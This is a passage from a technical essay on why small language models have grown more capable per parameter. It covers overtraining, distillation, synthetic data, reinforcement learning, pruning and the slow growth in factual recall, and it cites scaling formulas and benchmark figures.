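| Huang and colleagues | 23 billion | 28 billion |

About 30 billion is a better estimate than 60 billion, because three fits to different data all give values close to it. Their estimates of the ceiling vary more, but all are far below 220 billion.

### Why developers accept the extra training cost

Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10²³ operations. The refitted formula predicts that a 33-billion-parameter model could reach the same loss with 1.3 × 10²³, less than a fifth as many. But the smaller model saves 2 × (33 − 8) = 50 billion operations on every token it reads or writes in use, so it makes up for its extra training operations after about 12 trillion tokens.

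Sardana and colleagues turned this reasoning into a method for choosing a model's size. They fix the loss that a developer wants and look for the N and D that minimize

6ND + 2ND_use,

where D_use is the number of tokens the model will process over its lifetime. In one of their examples, a developer plans a 13-billion-parameter model and expects 2 trillion tokens of use. Training a 7-billion-parameter model to the same loss would lower total compute by 17%. For the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and 10 trillion tokens of use, the best choice is 13.6 billion parameters and 2.84 times the data, which saves 28%. When use is light compared with training, the rule of 20 is nearly optimal.

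These examples use the printed Chinchilla constants, so the estimated savings are probably too high. The method also requires developers to know the demand before training starts. But the direction of the result doesn't depend on the constants. As long as training on more tokens lowers the loss at all, enough use will justify a smaller model.

The calculation fits a company that runs its own model better than one that gives its model away, such as Meta, which does not pay for most of the computing that other people do with Llama. But a model that is cheap to run attracts more users, many of whom lack the memory to run a larger one. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) adds another reason to overtrain. Some systems generate many answers to each question, which makes the cost per token matter more.

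### Tokens per parameter since 2020

The ratio of training tokens to parameters has risen more than a thousandfold since GPT-3:

| Model | Year | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 2 |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 1 7B | 2023 | 6.7 billion | 1 trillion | 150 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2023 | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 290 |
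| Gemma 7B | 2024 | 7 billion | 6 trillion | 860 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2024 | 9 billion | 8 trillion | 890 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2025 | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 4,500 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 2025 | 7 billion | 6 trillion | 860 |

Developers often train every model in a family on roughly the same text, so the smallest models have the most training tokens per parameter. Alibaba trained each Qwen3 model on 36 trillion tokens, or about 60,000 per parameter for the 0.6-billion-parameter model.

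The ratio of training tokens to parameters has not risen steadily. For example, Olmo 3 7B has less than half the ratio of the older Llama 3 8B. In November 2026, Huang and colleagues published a survey of 257 base models whose developers had disclosed both parameter and training token counts. The median was about 6,800 tokens per parameter for dense models below 1 billion parameters, 1,040 for those with 1 to 10 billion, and 210 for those with 10 to 100 billion. Mixture-of-experts models had a median of 1,640 tokens per active parameter. The survey pools models from several years, so the newest small models may have higher ratios than these medians.

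### Diminishing returns and repeated text

Each doubling of the training text takes twice as much additional compute as the one before and improves the model less. With the refitted constants, going from 160 to 320 billion tokens makes an 8-billion-parameter model as good as an 11-billion-parameter model trained by the rule of 20. Going from 15 to 30 trillion tokens raises this equivalent size only from 33 to 36 billion parameters and takes another 7.2 × 10²³ operations.

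The losses of Alibaba's small models are consistent with this. Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained on 18 trillion tokens, had a loss about 1% lower than Qwen2-1.5B, trained on 7 trillion. The refitted formula predicts a drop of about 0.6% from the extra tokens alone. Both figures are small, but a close match would mean little because the formula's constants come from different text.

Small models do not seem to reach a point where more text stops helping. Sardana and colleagues trained a 150-million-parameter model whose loss was still falling, and whose test scores were still rising, at 10,000 tokens per parameter. They found no support for some researchers' suspicion that a model below about 30% of the compute-optimal size could never catch up, however long it trained. They trained larger models on at most 1,000 tokens per parameter, so the evidence is weaker for models of 8 billion parameters.

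The supply of good text is a separate limit. When it runs out, developers can go through the same text several times, though each pass is worth less than the one before. Huang and colleagues estimate the value of R passes over U different tokens as

D = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−(R−1)/R*))],

where R* is larger when there is more text per parameter. At 100 different tokens per parameter R* is 14.6, so four passes are worth about 3.7 passes over fresh text. Further repetition is less useful, and by the formula no number of passes would be worth more than 15.6. They tested only up to four passes, over which loss kept falling at every size.

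Moderate repetition is therefore nearly as good as new text, so a developer with 9 trillion good tokens can train a model almost as well as one with 36 trillion. A small model gains little from additional text, whether repeated or new, because at these ratios most of its loss above E comes from its size, and more text cannot reduce that part.

### Does overtraining make models harder to fine-tune?

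The losses discussed so far are those of base models, but most people use models that have had further training. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, tested whether longer pretraining still helps after this further training. They used OLMo-1B, an open model whose developers published versions saved at many points in training, and fine-tuned these versions to follow instructions.

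Before fine-tuning, the versions trained on more tokens always did better. After fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens did worse than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, by up to 3% on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and by about 2% on standard question-answering tests. It did about as well as the version trained on 1.5 trillion. The decline began at about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 per parameter. OLMo-7B showed no such decline, but it was trained on 3 trillion tokens, which is only about 430 per parameter.

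These versions came from a single training run, so they differed in learning rate as well as in the number of tokens. The learning rate is the size of the steps in which training changes the parameters, and developers usually lower it toward the end of a run. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues trained new models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. They then either fine-tuned the models or added random noise to the parameters. The same disturbance did more damage to models trained on more tokens. On some tasks the decline remained even with the best learning rate for fine-tuning.

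Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute this fragility mainly to the falling learning rate. They found that lowering the learning rate makes a model "sharper", meaning that small changes to its parameters alter its predictions more. In SmolLM3-3B, forgetting after fine-tuning rose suddenly at the point in pretraining where the developers had lowered the learning rate. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. The falling learning rate also can't be the whole explanation, since it fell to zero in all of the controlled runs and the longer ones were still more fragile.

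Developers can reduce the problem by keeping the learning rate constant instead of decaying it. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters this way. Before fine-tuning, these models scored 1.7 and 0.8 points below the best model trained with the usual decay, but after fine-tuning they scored 0.3 and 1.1 points above it. The advantage also appeared in an overtraining experiment with 2 trillion tokens.

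Springer's own group tested another remedy. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) took a 1-billion-parameter model already trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained it for another 50 billion. They used a method that favors parameter values where small changes keep the loss low. The model then lost 31% less of its earlier ability when fine-tuned on mathematics, and 40% less when compressed to 4 bits per parameter. The second result matters for home users, who often run models at 4 bits.

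Fragility after overtraining therefore looks real but modest, and at least partly avoidable. Nobody has shown it in an 8-billion-parameter model at the tokens-per-parameter ratios now common. If the threshold depends on that ratio, Llama 3 8B is somewhat below the threshold and Qwen3-8B is well above it. The densing law's figures would not reflect the damage in any case, because the Tsinghua team measured base models.

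### How much of the growth in density this explains

The Tsinghua team's reference models were trained on 1 trillion tokens. Llama 1 was trained on 1 to 1.4 trillion, so its density should have been about 1 if only the number of tokens mattered, but its measured density was below 0.1. Google trained Gemma-2-9B on 8 trillion tokens, for which the refitted Chinchilla formula gives a density of about 2.5. Its measured density was about 3.

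More text can thus account for most of the rise in density from 1 to 3, but almost none of the rise from below 0.1 to 1. Density grew at least 30-fold between these models, or nearly five doublings. The number of tokens accounts for a little over one of those doublings, or fewer than three with the printed constants. This estimate is rough because the Tsinghua team fitted its formula to the loss on test answers, where the constants may differ from those for ordinary text.

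The team believes larger and cleaner training sets drove most of the growth. If so, data quality contributed more than quantity by this calculation. Other differences between Llama 1 and the reference models, such as architecture and training on test-like questions, may also have contributed.

Zhang and colleagues' comparison at equal training compute suggests that long training played a bigger role, but mainly after mid-2024, by which time most of this rise had already happened. Scores can also rise steeply when loss falls only slightly, in which case a formula for loss would understate how much longer training raises the score on a particular test.

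However, training on more data cannot sustain the trend for long. Under the refitted constants, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens has a density of about 2.9, and unlimited text would raise it to about 7. If density doubled every 3.5 months, it would grow that much in less than five months.

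## Distillation, selected data and reinforcement learning

Alibaba's Qwen models improved more than the growth in their training text can explain. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), each Qwen3 base model performs about as well as a Qwen2.5 model roughly twice its size. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, for example, is comparable to the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on twice as many tokens, but by the refitted Chinchilla formula, a model with only that advantage would need about 12 billion parameters to match the older one. Qwen3-8B scores higher than Qwen2.5-14B on GPQA (44.4% against 32.8%) and MATH (60.8% against 55.6%), but lower on MMLU (76.9% against 79.7%). Alibaba attributes the improvement to better pretraining data, training strategy and architecture.

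### Selecting and writing better training text

Microsoft's Phi models are the best-known attempt to use better training text instead of more of it. Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argued in *Textbooks Are All You Need* that most public code teaches little, because it depends on other files, only sets options, or buries its logic in undocumented functions. They had GPT-4 rate about 100,000 code files for their value to a beginner, trained a small classifier to predict the ratings, and used it to cut 35 billion tokens of Python code to about 6 billion. GPT-3.5 then wrote just under 1 billion tokens of Python textbooks and 180 million tokens of exercises with solutions. A model given the same prompt repeatedly writes nearly the same text each time, so the team varied the topics and intended readers of the textbooks and the function names in the exercises.

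Selection helped even without the synthetic textbooks. A model with 350 million parameters stalled at 12.2% on HumanEval when trained on the unfiltered code. With the filtered code it reached 17.7% in less than half as many training steps, and adding the textbooks raised this to 20.1%. The main model, phi-1, had 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 50 billion tokens, counting repeats. It scored 50.6% on HumanEval, compared with 33.6% for StarCoder, which has 15.5 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens.

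Much of phi-1's lead came from the exercises, which raised its HumanEval score from 29% to 51%. The team checked them for close matches to the HumanEval problems, but they have the same format, so the model was still trained for the test. Dominguez-Olmedo later showed that this kind of training can account for the whole lead of newer models over older ones.

Microsoft then applied the method to other subjects. For phi-1.5 (*Textbooks Are All You Need II*, 2023), it added about 20 billion tokens of textbook-like text on 20,000 topics. Synthetic text later made up most of the training data for Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes 50 types of synthetic data totaling about 400 billion tokens. Training used about 10 trillion tokens in all, so the model must have seen much of the synthetic text many times.

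Abdin and colleagues explain why such text may be easier to learn from. A person who writes up a solution may put the final answer first, having worked it out elsewhere, and a model learning to predict the next token cannot derive it at that point. When a model writes the solution, each token follows from the ones before it. The team started from passages in web pages, books and code, had a model turn them into exercises or discussions, and had it criticize and revise its drafts. They ran the code to check it where possible. For collected questions, they generated several answers to each, dropped those where all the answers agreed or none did, and kept the majority answer for the rest. These checks can make the training answers better than the teacher's typical answer.

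Phi-4's gain in density was specific to certain skills. It outscored its teacher, GPT-4o, on GPQA (56.1% against 50.6%) and MATH (80.4% against 74.6%). On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, it scored 3.0%, below both GPT-4o (39.4%) and its own predecessor of the same size (7.6%).

The Phi models have also been suspected of training on data that resembles the tests too closely. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 1,205 new problems that people wrote in the style of GSM8K. Nearly all the Phi models tested did worse on these than on the original problems. Phi-2 lost 6%, so its public score was inflated, but it still solved over half of the new problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which has more than 25 times the parameters.

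Microsoft tested Phi-4 on the American high-school mathematics contests of November 2024, which took place after the company had collected all the training data. Phi-4 beat much larger models, which is good evidence that its score did not come from leaked answers. It may still have benefited from training on similar problems, since the kinds of questions in these contests change little from year to year.

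### Learning from a teacher's probabilities or its answers

Training on text written by a larger model is a form of distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from a larger "teacher". The student trains on the teacher's answers as it would on any other text. The developer needs only those answers, so the method works even if the teacher is available to outsiders only through a paid service.

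A developer who can run the teacher directly can also use its probabilities. Suppose a training text reads "she poured the coffee into a mug". Ordinary training raises the probability of "mug" and treats every other continuation as equally wrong. A teacher might give 50% to "cup", 30% to "mug" and almost nothing to "piano", so the student also learns which other words would have been reasonable. The student minimizes

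−Σ p(a) ln q(a),

where p(a) is the teacher's probability for token a, q(a) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. In ordinary training, p is 1 for the token in the text and 0 for all others.

Developers often combine the two methods. In the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the student first trains on answers from its teachers. It then generates its own answers, and training moves its probabilities toward the teacher's at each token. The student therefore gets corrections on its own mistakes, which may never appear in the teacher's answers.

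### When distillation beats ordinary training

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured when learning from a teacher's probabilities is worth the cost. The team, mostly from Apple, trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. They fitted this formula for the student's loss:

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T / (d₁L̃_S))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) × (A/N_S^α + B/D_S^β)^γ.

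L_T is the teacher's loss, and N_S and D_S are the student's parameters and training tokens. L̃_S is the loss the student would reach by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The other letters are positive constants from the fit. As in the Chinchilla formula, the last factor shrinks when the student is larger or trains on more tokens. The formula omits the teacher's size because only the teacher's loss matters.

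A better teacher lowers the formula's first term, the teacher's loss, but raises the second, the student's shortfall from the teacher. Past a certain point, the second term rises faster than the first falls, so a better teacher produces a worse student. This capacity gap arises because a weak student cannot closely imitate a strong teacher's predictions. The formula does not fit every case, because its second term is always positive and it therefore predicts a higher loss for every student than for its teacher, yet some students in the experiments did better than their teachers.

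Distillation takes more compute per token than ordinary training. Training a student with N_S parameters takes about 6N_S operations per token, and running a teacher with N_T parameters on the same text takes another 2N_T. For an 8-billion-parameter student and a 24-billion-parameter teacher, each comes to 48 billion operations, so the teacher doubles the compute. If the developer also has to train the teacher, that adds 6N_T operations for every token the teacher is trained on.

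Busbridge and colleagues conclude that distillation is more efficient than ordinary training only if two conditions are met. First, the student's training budget must be below a threshold, because ordinary training always catches up given enough text. This threshold is higher for larger students. Second, the teacher must already exist or have other uses, such as serving customers or teaching several students. A developer who has no teacher and wants a single small model would do better to use all the compute to train that model directly.

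These results are for loss on English web text. The exact thresholds may not carry over, because small models now train on far more than 512 billion tokens and test scores need not follow loss closely. The second condition is more likely to carry over, since it would be surprising if training another model first made better use of a fixed amount of compute than training the small model directly.

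### Reinforcement learning and the DeepSeek comparison

A model can also improve without a teacher if a program can check its answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. The Chinese company DeepSeek used this method for its reasoning model R1, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question the model wrote 16 answers, and each answer's reward r was compared with the rest of its group through

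A = (r − mean) / (standard deviation).

If 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn a reward of 1, A is 1.73 for each right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. Training then raises the probability of the right answers and lowers that of the wrong ones. If all 16 are wrong, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question, so a weak model learns little from hard problems.

DeepSeek compared reinforcement learning with distillation at a fixed model size. It trained one copy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, and another on about 800,000 examples generated with R1, without reinforcement learning.

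| Test | Reinforcement learning | Distillation from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH (500 problems) | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

The distilled model scored higher on every test, most clearly on the hardest mathematics. The comparison favors distillation by leaving out the cost of training R1, which has 671 billion parameters. It therefore shows which method a developer should choose once R1 already exists.

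DeepSeek had mixed results applying reinforcement learning to smaller models. In early experiments, the method failed to improve a 7-billion-parameter model on AIME, and the model's longer answers became repetitive. But a different 7-billion-parameter model, which Alibaba had specialized for mathematics, reached 22.3% on AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own post-trained version. Reinforcement learning can therefore work on a small model, though a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored higher, at 55.5%.

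Alibaba found a similar advantage for distillation with Qwen3-8B. Distillation on the student's own answers brought the model to 74.4% on AIME 2024 in 1,800 hours of processor time, while reinforcement learning reached 67.6% in 17,920 hours. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the difference to the amount of feedback. Reinforcement learning gives one reward for a whole answer, which may be thousands of tokens long, while the teacher model in distillation gives a target for each token.

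The two methods also work together. DeepSeek expects reinforcement learning would substantially improve its distilled models. Mistral, a French developer, trains its small reasoning models first on worked examples, then with reinforcement learning.

### Are compressed models denser than their originals?

Most of the compressed models tested in *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) were less dense than the larger models they came from, which at first seems to contradict these successes. A developer may compress a model by pruning it (removing layers or making them narrower) and then retraining it with the original as teacher, or may only train a smaller model to learn from the larger one. Compression raises density if the effective size falls by a smaller proportion than the actual size. Google's Gemma-2-9B was denser than its teacher, Gemma-2-27B, but Gemma-2-2B, two small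 Llama 3.2 models and Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B were all less dense than their originals.

Xiao and colleagues suspect that developers trained the compressed models too little, and one version of the Minitron model supports this. *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024) describes this version, which keeps 16 of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B and was retrained on about 94 billion tokens, well under 1% of the text used to train the original. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that it kept only 49% of the original's score on GSM8K and 34% on MBPP+, a coding test, although Minitron's developers got better results with further post-training.

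Pruning too much at once also does damage. *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026) tried to prune Qwen3-32B to 3.4 billion parameters in a single step. Before retraining, the best version was about as uncertain of the next token as if it were picking at random from 15,300 options, so it had hardly any advantage over a model starting from random weights.

Mistral avoided both problems with its Ministral 3 models. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes how the company pruned a 24-billion-parameter parent to 14 billion parameters, retrained it on the parent's probabilities, then repeated the process to reach 8 billion and 3 billion. Each model trained on 1 to 3 trillion tokens. The 14-, 8- and 3-billion-parameter base models scored 67.6%, 62.6% and 60.1% on MATH, against the parent's 55.8%, so on that test all three are certainly denser than the parent, and the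 smallest is at least eight times as dense.

On tests where the smaller models score lower, the answer depends on how much lower they should be expected to score because of their size. Mistral ran Qwen3 base models through the same evaluation, so their scores can serve as a rough comparison. The table shows values interpolated between those models' scores on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU.

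| Model | MMLU-Redux | Qwen3 size with the same score | Divided by actual size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent, 24 billion | 82.7% | 12.3 billion | 0.51 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 82.0% | 11.2 billion | 0.80 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 79.3% | 7.8 billion | 0.98 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 73.5% | 2.5 billion | 0.83 |

By this measure, all three are also denser than their parent on broad knowledge. The figure for the smallest is the least certain, because it lies below the range of the Qwen3 models in Mistral's comparison. The Tsinghua team used a different reference model, which could give different ratios.

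The 2024 finding therefore no longer holds as a general rule, though it still describes models that developers cut heavily and retrained briefly. It is less clear how much of Ministral's gain came from compression itself. The parent's probabilities alone are unlikely to have made the students better at mathematics than the parent, so the new training text probably helped. Mistral also found that post-trained teachers produce students with higher benchmark scores. A base model can therefore pick up some effects of post-training from its teacher, which weakens the Tsinghua team's safeguard of measuring only base models.

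### Density per parameter and per operation

Reasoning models gain much of their advantage by writing more. On contest problems from 2024, R1 solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 tokens. Mistral raised the token limit for its small reasoning models from 32,000 to 80,000 during reinforcement learning, and their scores rose because they could finish reasoning on the hardest problems.

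A parameter count misses this cost. Suppose a model with 7 billion parameters reasons at R1's length and matches a 70-billion-parameter reference model that answers at GPT-4o's length:

| | Small model | Reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens per answer | 8,793 | 711 |
| Operations per answer, at 2N per token | 1.23 × 10¹⁴ | 1.00 × 10¹⁴ |

The small model's capability density is 70/7 = 10. The Tsinghua team's proposed alternative compares operations per answer and gives 1.00/1.23 = 0.81, so by that measure the small model is slightly less efficient than the reference. The true figure would be lower, since each token requires somewhat more computation as the text grows longer.

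The better measure depends on the user. The second suits a company that pays for every operation. On a home computer, memory is often the tighter limit. At 4 bits per parameter, the larger model would need about 40 gigabytes, more than an RTX 5090 holds, while the smaller one would need about 4. At the card's full memory bandwidth, the smaller model would take about 20 seconds to write its 8,793 tokens. For someone who can wait that long, a density of 10 describes the practical gain well.

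Extra tokens help only a model that has learned to use them. In DeepSeek's tests, taking the majority answer from 64 attempts raised GPT-4o's score on AIME 2024 only from 9.3% to 13.4%. The distilled 7-billion-parameter model reached 55.5% with single attempts. Training on R1's reasoning had taught it to use long answers productively, which is a real improvement in capability at a given size.

Models also differ widely in how many tokens they generate. Abdin and colleagues noted that QwQ, an early reasoning model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters, used four times as many tokens as Phi-4 on the 2024 contests, and so about nine times as many operations. Among newer models, The Decoder's *Thinking Machines bets on efficiency over size with its second model* reports that Inkling Small, an open model from the company Thinking Machines, averages 24,000 tokens per task, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4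 mini averages 78,000. Two models with the same score and the same number of active parameters could therefore differ threefold in computation per task.

### Why larger models have to come first

Most of these gains required a larger model. GPT-3.5 generated phi-1's textbooks, GPT-4o served as a teacher model for Phi-4, and DeepSeek trained its small models on R1's outputs. Extending the density trend into the future therefore assumes a continuing supply of better teachers. If the largest models stopped improving, small ones could keep catching up for a while, but the gains from training on larger models' outputs would then shrink. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical, but that going beyond current abilities may still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

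A sudden advance in large models can reach small ones quickly. DeepSeek published its distilled models together with R1, so there was almost no frontier lag between its own large and small models. Forecasters who looked only at small models' earlier progress would have had little reason to expect such a jump.

A student model can outperform its teacher. Phi-4 surpassed GPT-4o on two tests, and Ministral surpassed its parent in mathematics. Both results are in fields where developers can check answers or choose suitable problems. For knowledge that a program cannot check, the teacher's errors are harder to filter out, and the student is less likely to surpass the teacher.

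Distillation also complicates forecasts of training compute. Ministral 3 8B and Qwen3-8B have nearly the same score on MMLU-Redux, and Ministral leads by five points on MATH. Training Qwen3-8B on Alibaba's 36 trillion tokens would take about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations. Even at 3 trillion tokens, and including the compute used to run the teacher, Ministral 3 8B needed only about 2.9 × 10²³, a sixth as many. That figure excludes the compute used to train the 24-billion-parameter parent and the 14-billion-parameter model in between. It is appropriate for a company that already has the parent, but an estimate of the compute needed to reach a new level of ability for the first time has to include the parent's training as well.

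## What small models still lack: rare facts and rare skills

Small models have gained far less in factual recall than in mathematics and coding. Phi-4, for example, outscored its teacher model in mathematics but did worse than its predecessor on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. A common explanation is that a model can compress a skill into a few general procedures but must store every fact separately.

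### Why facts take up space

A model that has learned a procedure can apply it to cases it has never seen. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 2¹⁰⁰, a 31-digit number. A model that can multiply can calculate this number without having stored it.

Bojie Li (2026) argues in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that an institution's founding year is different. If the plausible years run from about 1500 to 2025, there are around 500 possibilities, and identifying one takes log₂(500), or about 9 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. No rule yields the year, so a model that reliably gives it must store those 9 bits in its parameters.

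Li divides a model's parameters into those that store facts, those that carry out procedures and those that handle language. Better training can shrink the last two groups, but facts need a minimum number of bits regardless of training. By the same reasoning, using fewer parameters for procedures would free some space for facts, so recall could still improve a little at a fixed model size.

### How much a 3-billion-parameter model could hold

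In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2024) measured how many bits of factual knowledge language models can store per parameter. They invented up to 20 million people, gave each a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and trained models from scratch on the resulting biographies. They used each model's accuracy in reproducing these details to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored. Models of many sizes and shapes reached about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit when each appeared 100 times.

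Morris and colleagues trained small models on random sequences of tokens. Random sequences contain no patterns, so a model can only predict them better by memorizing them. As the data set grew, the amount memorized rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. This figure counts anything that makes a sequence more predictable. Allen-Zhu and Li's models could also answer questions about the facts they had memorized, so their figure of 2 bits is the better guide to usable knowledge. The result also depends on the set-up, since *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits from an experiment modeled on that of Morris and colleagues.

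The invented biographies make these numbers easier to picture. There are 67,200 possible birth dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 majors, 263 employers and two pronouns. The details of one person, apart from the name, therefore take

log₂(67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263 × 2) ≈ 48 bits.

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 3 billion parameters could hold 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, which is enough for about 125 million people. It would hold far fewer under less favorable conditions:

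| Condition | Bits per parameter | Total for 3 billion parameters | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 presentations of each fact | 2 | 6 billion bits | 125 million |
| The same, then compressed to 4 bits per parameter | 0.7 | 2.1 billion bits | 44 million |
| 100 presentations | 1 | 3 billion bits | 63 million |
| 100 presentations, with seven times as much useless text | 0.05 | 0.15 billion bits | 3 million |

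The second row matters most to home users. Compressing models to 8 bits removed no knowledge in these experiments, so a gigabyte of 8-bit parameters can hold more facts than a gigabyte of 4-bit ones, even though it contains half as many parameters. A model that stores much less than its limit may lose less when compressed.

The last row shows the 20-fold loss caused by useless text. Allen-Zhu and Li reduced it to twofold by putting a marker in front of the useful text, much as a web address identifies an encyclopedia article.

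Small models have room for more facts than they recall. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which a 7-billion-parameter model could hold. Yet *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B answered only 7% of SimpleQA questions based on Wikipedia articles. Ordinary training is a likelier cause than lack of space alone, because it presents most of these facts too rarely, among too much other text.

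### Recall has hardly improved at a fixed size

Li's study tests whether newer models recall more facts than older ones of the same size. It uses 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200, from facts that almost any model can recall to facts that almost none can. Many come from Wikidata, a public database, and ask for details such as the year a museum opened. Others ask for a computer scientist's field and one piece of their work. Each question's tier depends on which of six reference models answer it correctly. For example, a question belongs in the third tier if Qwen3-32B answers it correctly and Qwen2.5-7B does not.

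The first version of the study, from April 2026, covered 89 open models with 0.135 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters. Scores rose with the logarithm of size, by about 15 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. To look for improvement over time, Li fitted

score = b₀ + b₁ log₁₀ N + b₂t,

where t is the release date in months. The coefficient b₂ is the monthly change in score among models of equal size. If density doubled every 3.5 months for recall too, each month would help a model as much as 22% more parameters, and Li calculated that b₂ would be +0.0117. The measured value was −0.0010, with a 95% interval from −0.0031 to +0.0008.

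Two outside researchers re-ran the analysis and found serious errors. The study subtracted points for wrong answers, but Li's code raised negative tier scores to zero, although the paper said it did not. This mostly helped small models, which guess wrongly more often. The researchers also flagged 131 questions (9.4%) as ambiguous or wrong, many because several people share a name. After both corrections, size explained 82% of the variation in scores instead of 92%, and the estimated size of GPT-5.5, a closed OpenAI model, fell from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion.

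The finding of no improvement over time held in every check. The researchers allowed for differences between developers and between model families, left out reasoning variants, dropped the open reference models, and scored with and without the floor at zero. The coefficient stayed within 0.004 of zero throughout.

Li has since revised the study, removing 89 flawed questions and the penalty for wrong answers. Across 100 open models released from September 2023 to June 2026, the coefficient is now +0.0013, with an interval from −0.0004 to +0.0033, against a prediction of +0.0129. The penalty had rewarded models for declining to answer instead of guessing. Since the coefficient is near zero with or without it, changes in how readily models guess probably do not explain the result. The estimate for GPT-5.5 is now 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion, so the method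 gives only a rough estimate of any particular closed model's size.

The revised interval is consistent with slow growth. At its upper end, factual density doubles every 14 months, and at its central value it doubles in nearly three years. Both are much slower than doubling every 3.5 months, but the data don't quite support a conclusion of "no improvement".

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, found a similar dependence on size using a different task. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked the answers against publication databases. Among 16 dense models, size and the number of published works on the topic together explained 60% of the variation in accuracy. In the Llama family, ten times as many parameters raised accuracy by about 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. Across families, ten times as many publications raised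 it by about 0.08. By these rough figures, a model one-tenth the size of another would need a topic with about 600 times as many publications to be equally accurate.

Whether a model recalls a fact depends more on how often text states that fact than on how famous its subject is. In Li's data on well-known institutions and places, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding year only 47%. Text about a famous bridge nearly always includes its name but seldom gives the year it opened.

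A mixture-of-experts model's recall seems to depend mainly on its total number of parameters. Among such models, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in Li's scores, while active parameters explained 41%. Gemma 4's mixture-of-experts model should therefore recall facts more like a 25-billion-parameter model than a 4-billion-parameter one. Reasoning before answering helps recall only a little, adding 2.3 percentage points on average and nothing in the hardest tier.

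### What this means for the densing law

Li also estimated the monthly change at equal size on standard tests, using scores that developers had published for open models:

| Test | Models | Change per month, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 10 | +0.03 |
| MMLU | 30 | +0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | +0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | +1.99 |

Ten models are too few to conclude much from SimpleQA alone, but its result agrees with the result on Li's own questions. The other tests all show clear progress, including a gain of 24 points a year on GPQA Diamond.

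Li overstates the result by calling it a falsification of the densing law. Xiao and colleagues did not claim that the law held for rare facts, and their five tests contain few of them. They also fitted their line to the densest model at each date, whereas Li's regression includes every model. A fair test of the law would compare the best models for recall at each date. Including every model does not explain the contrast between tests, however, because Li used the same kind of regression for all of them.

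The law therefore holds at most for abilities like those its tests measure. A forecaster can use it to estimate when a 4-billion-parameter model might match today's 30-billion-parameter models in mathematics, but not when it might recall as many facts.

### VibeThinker-3B

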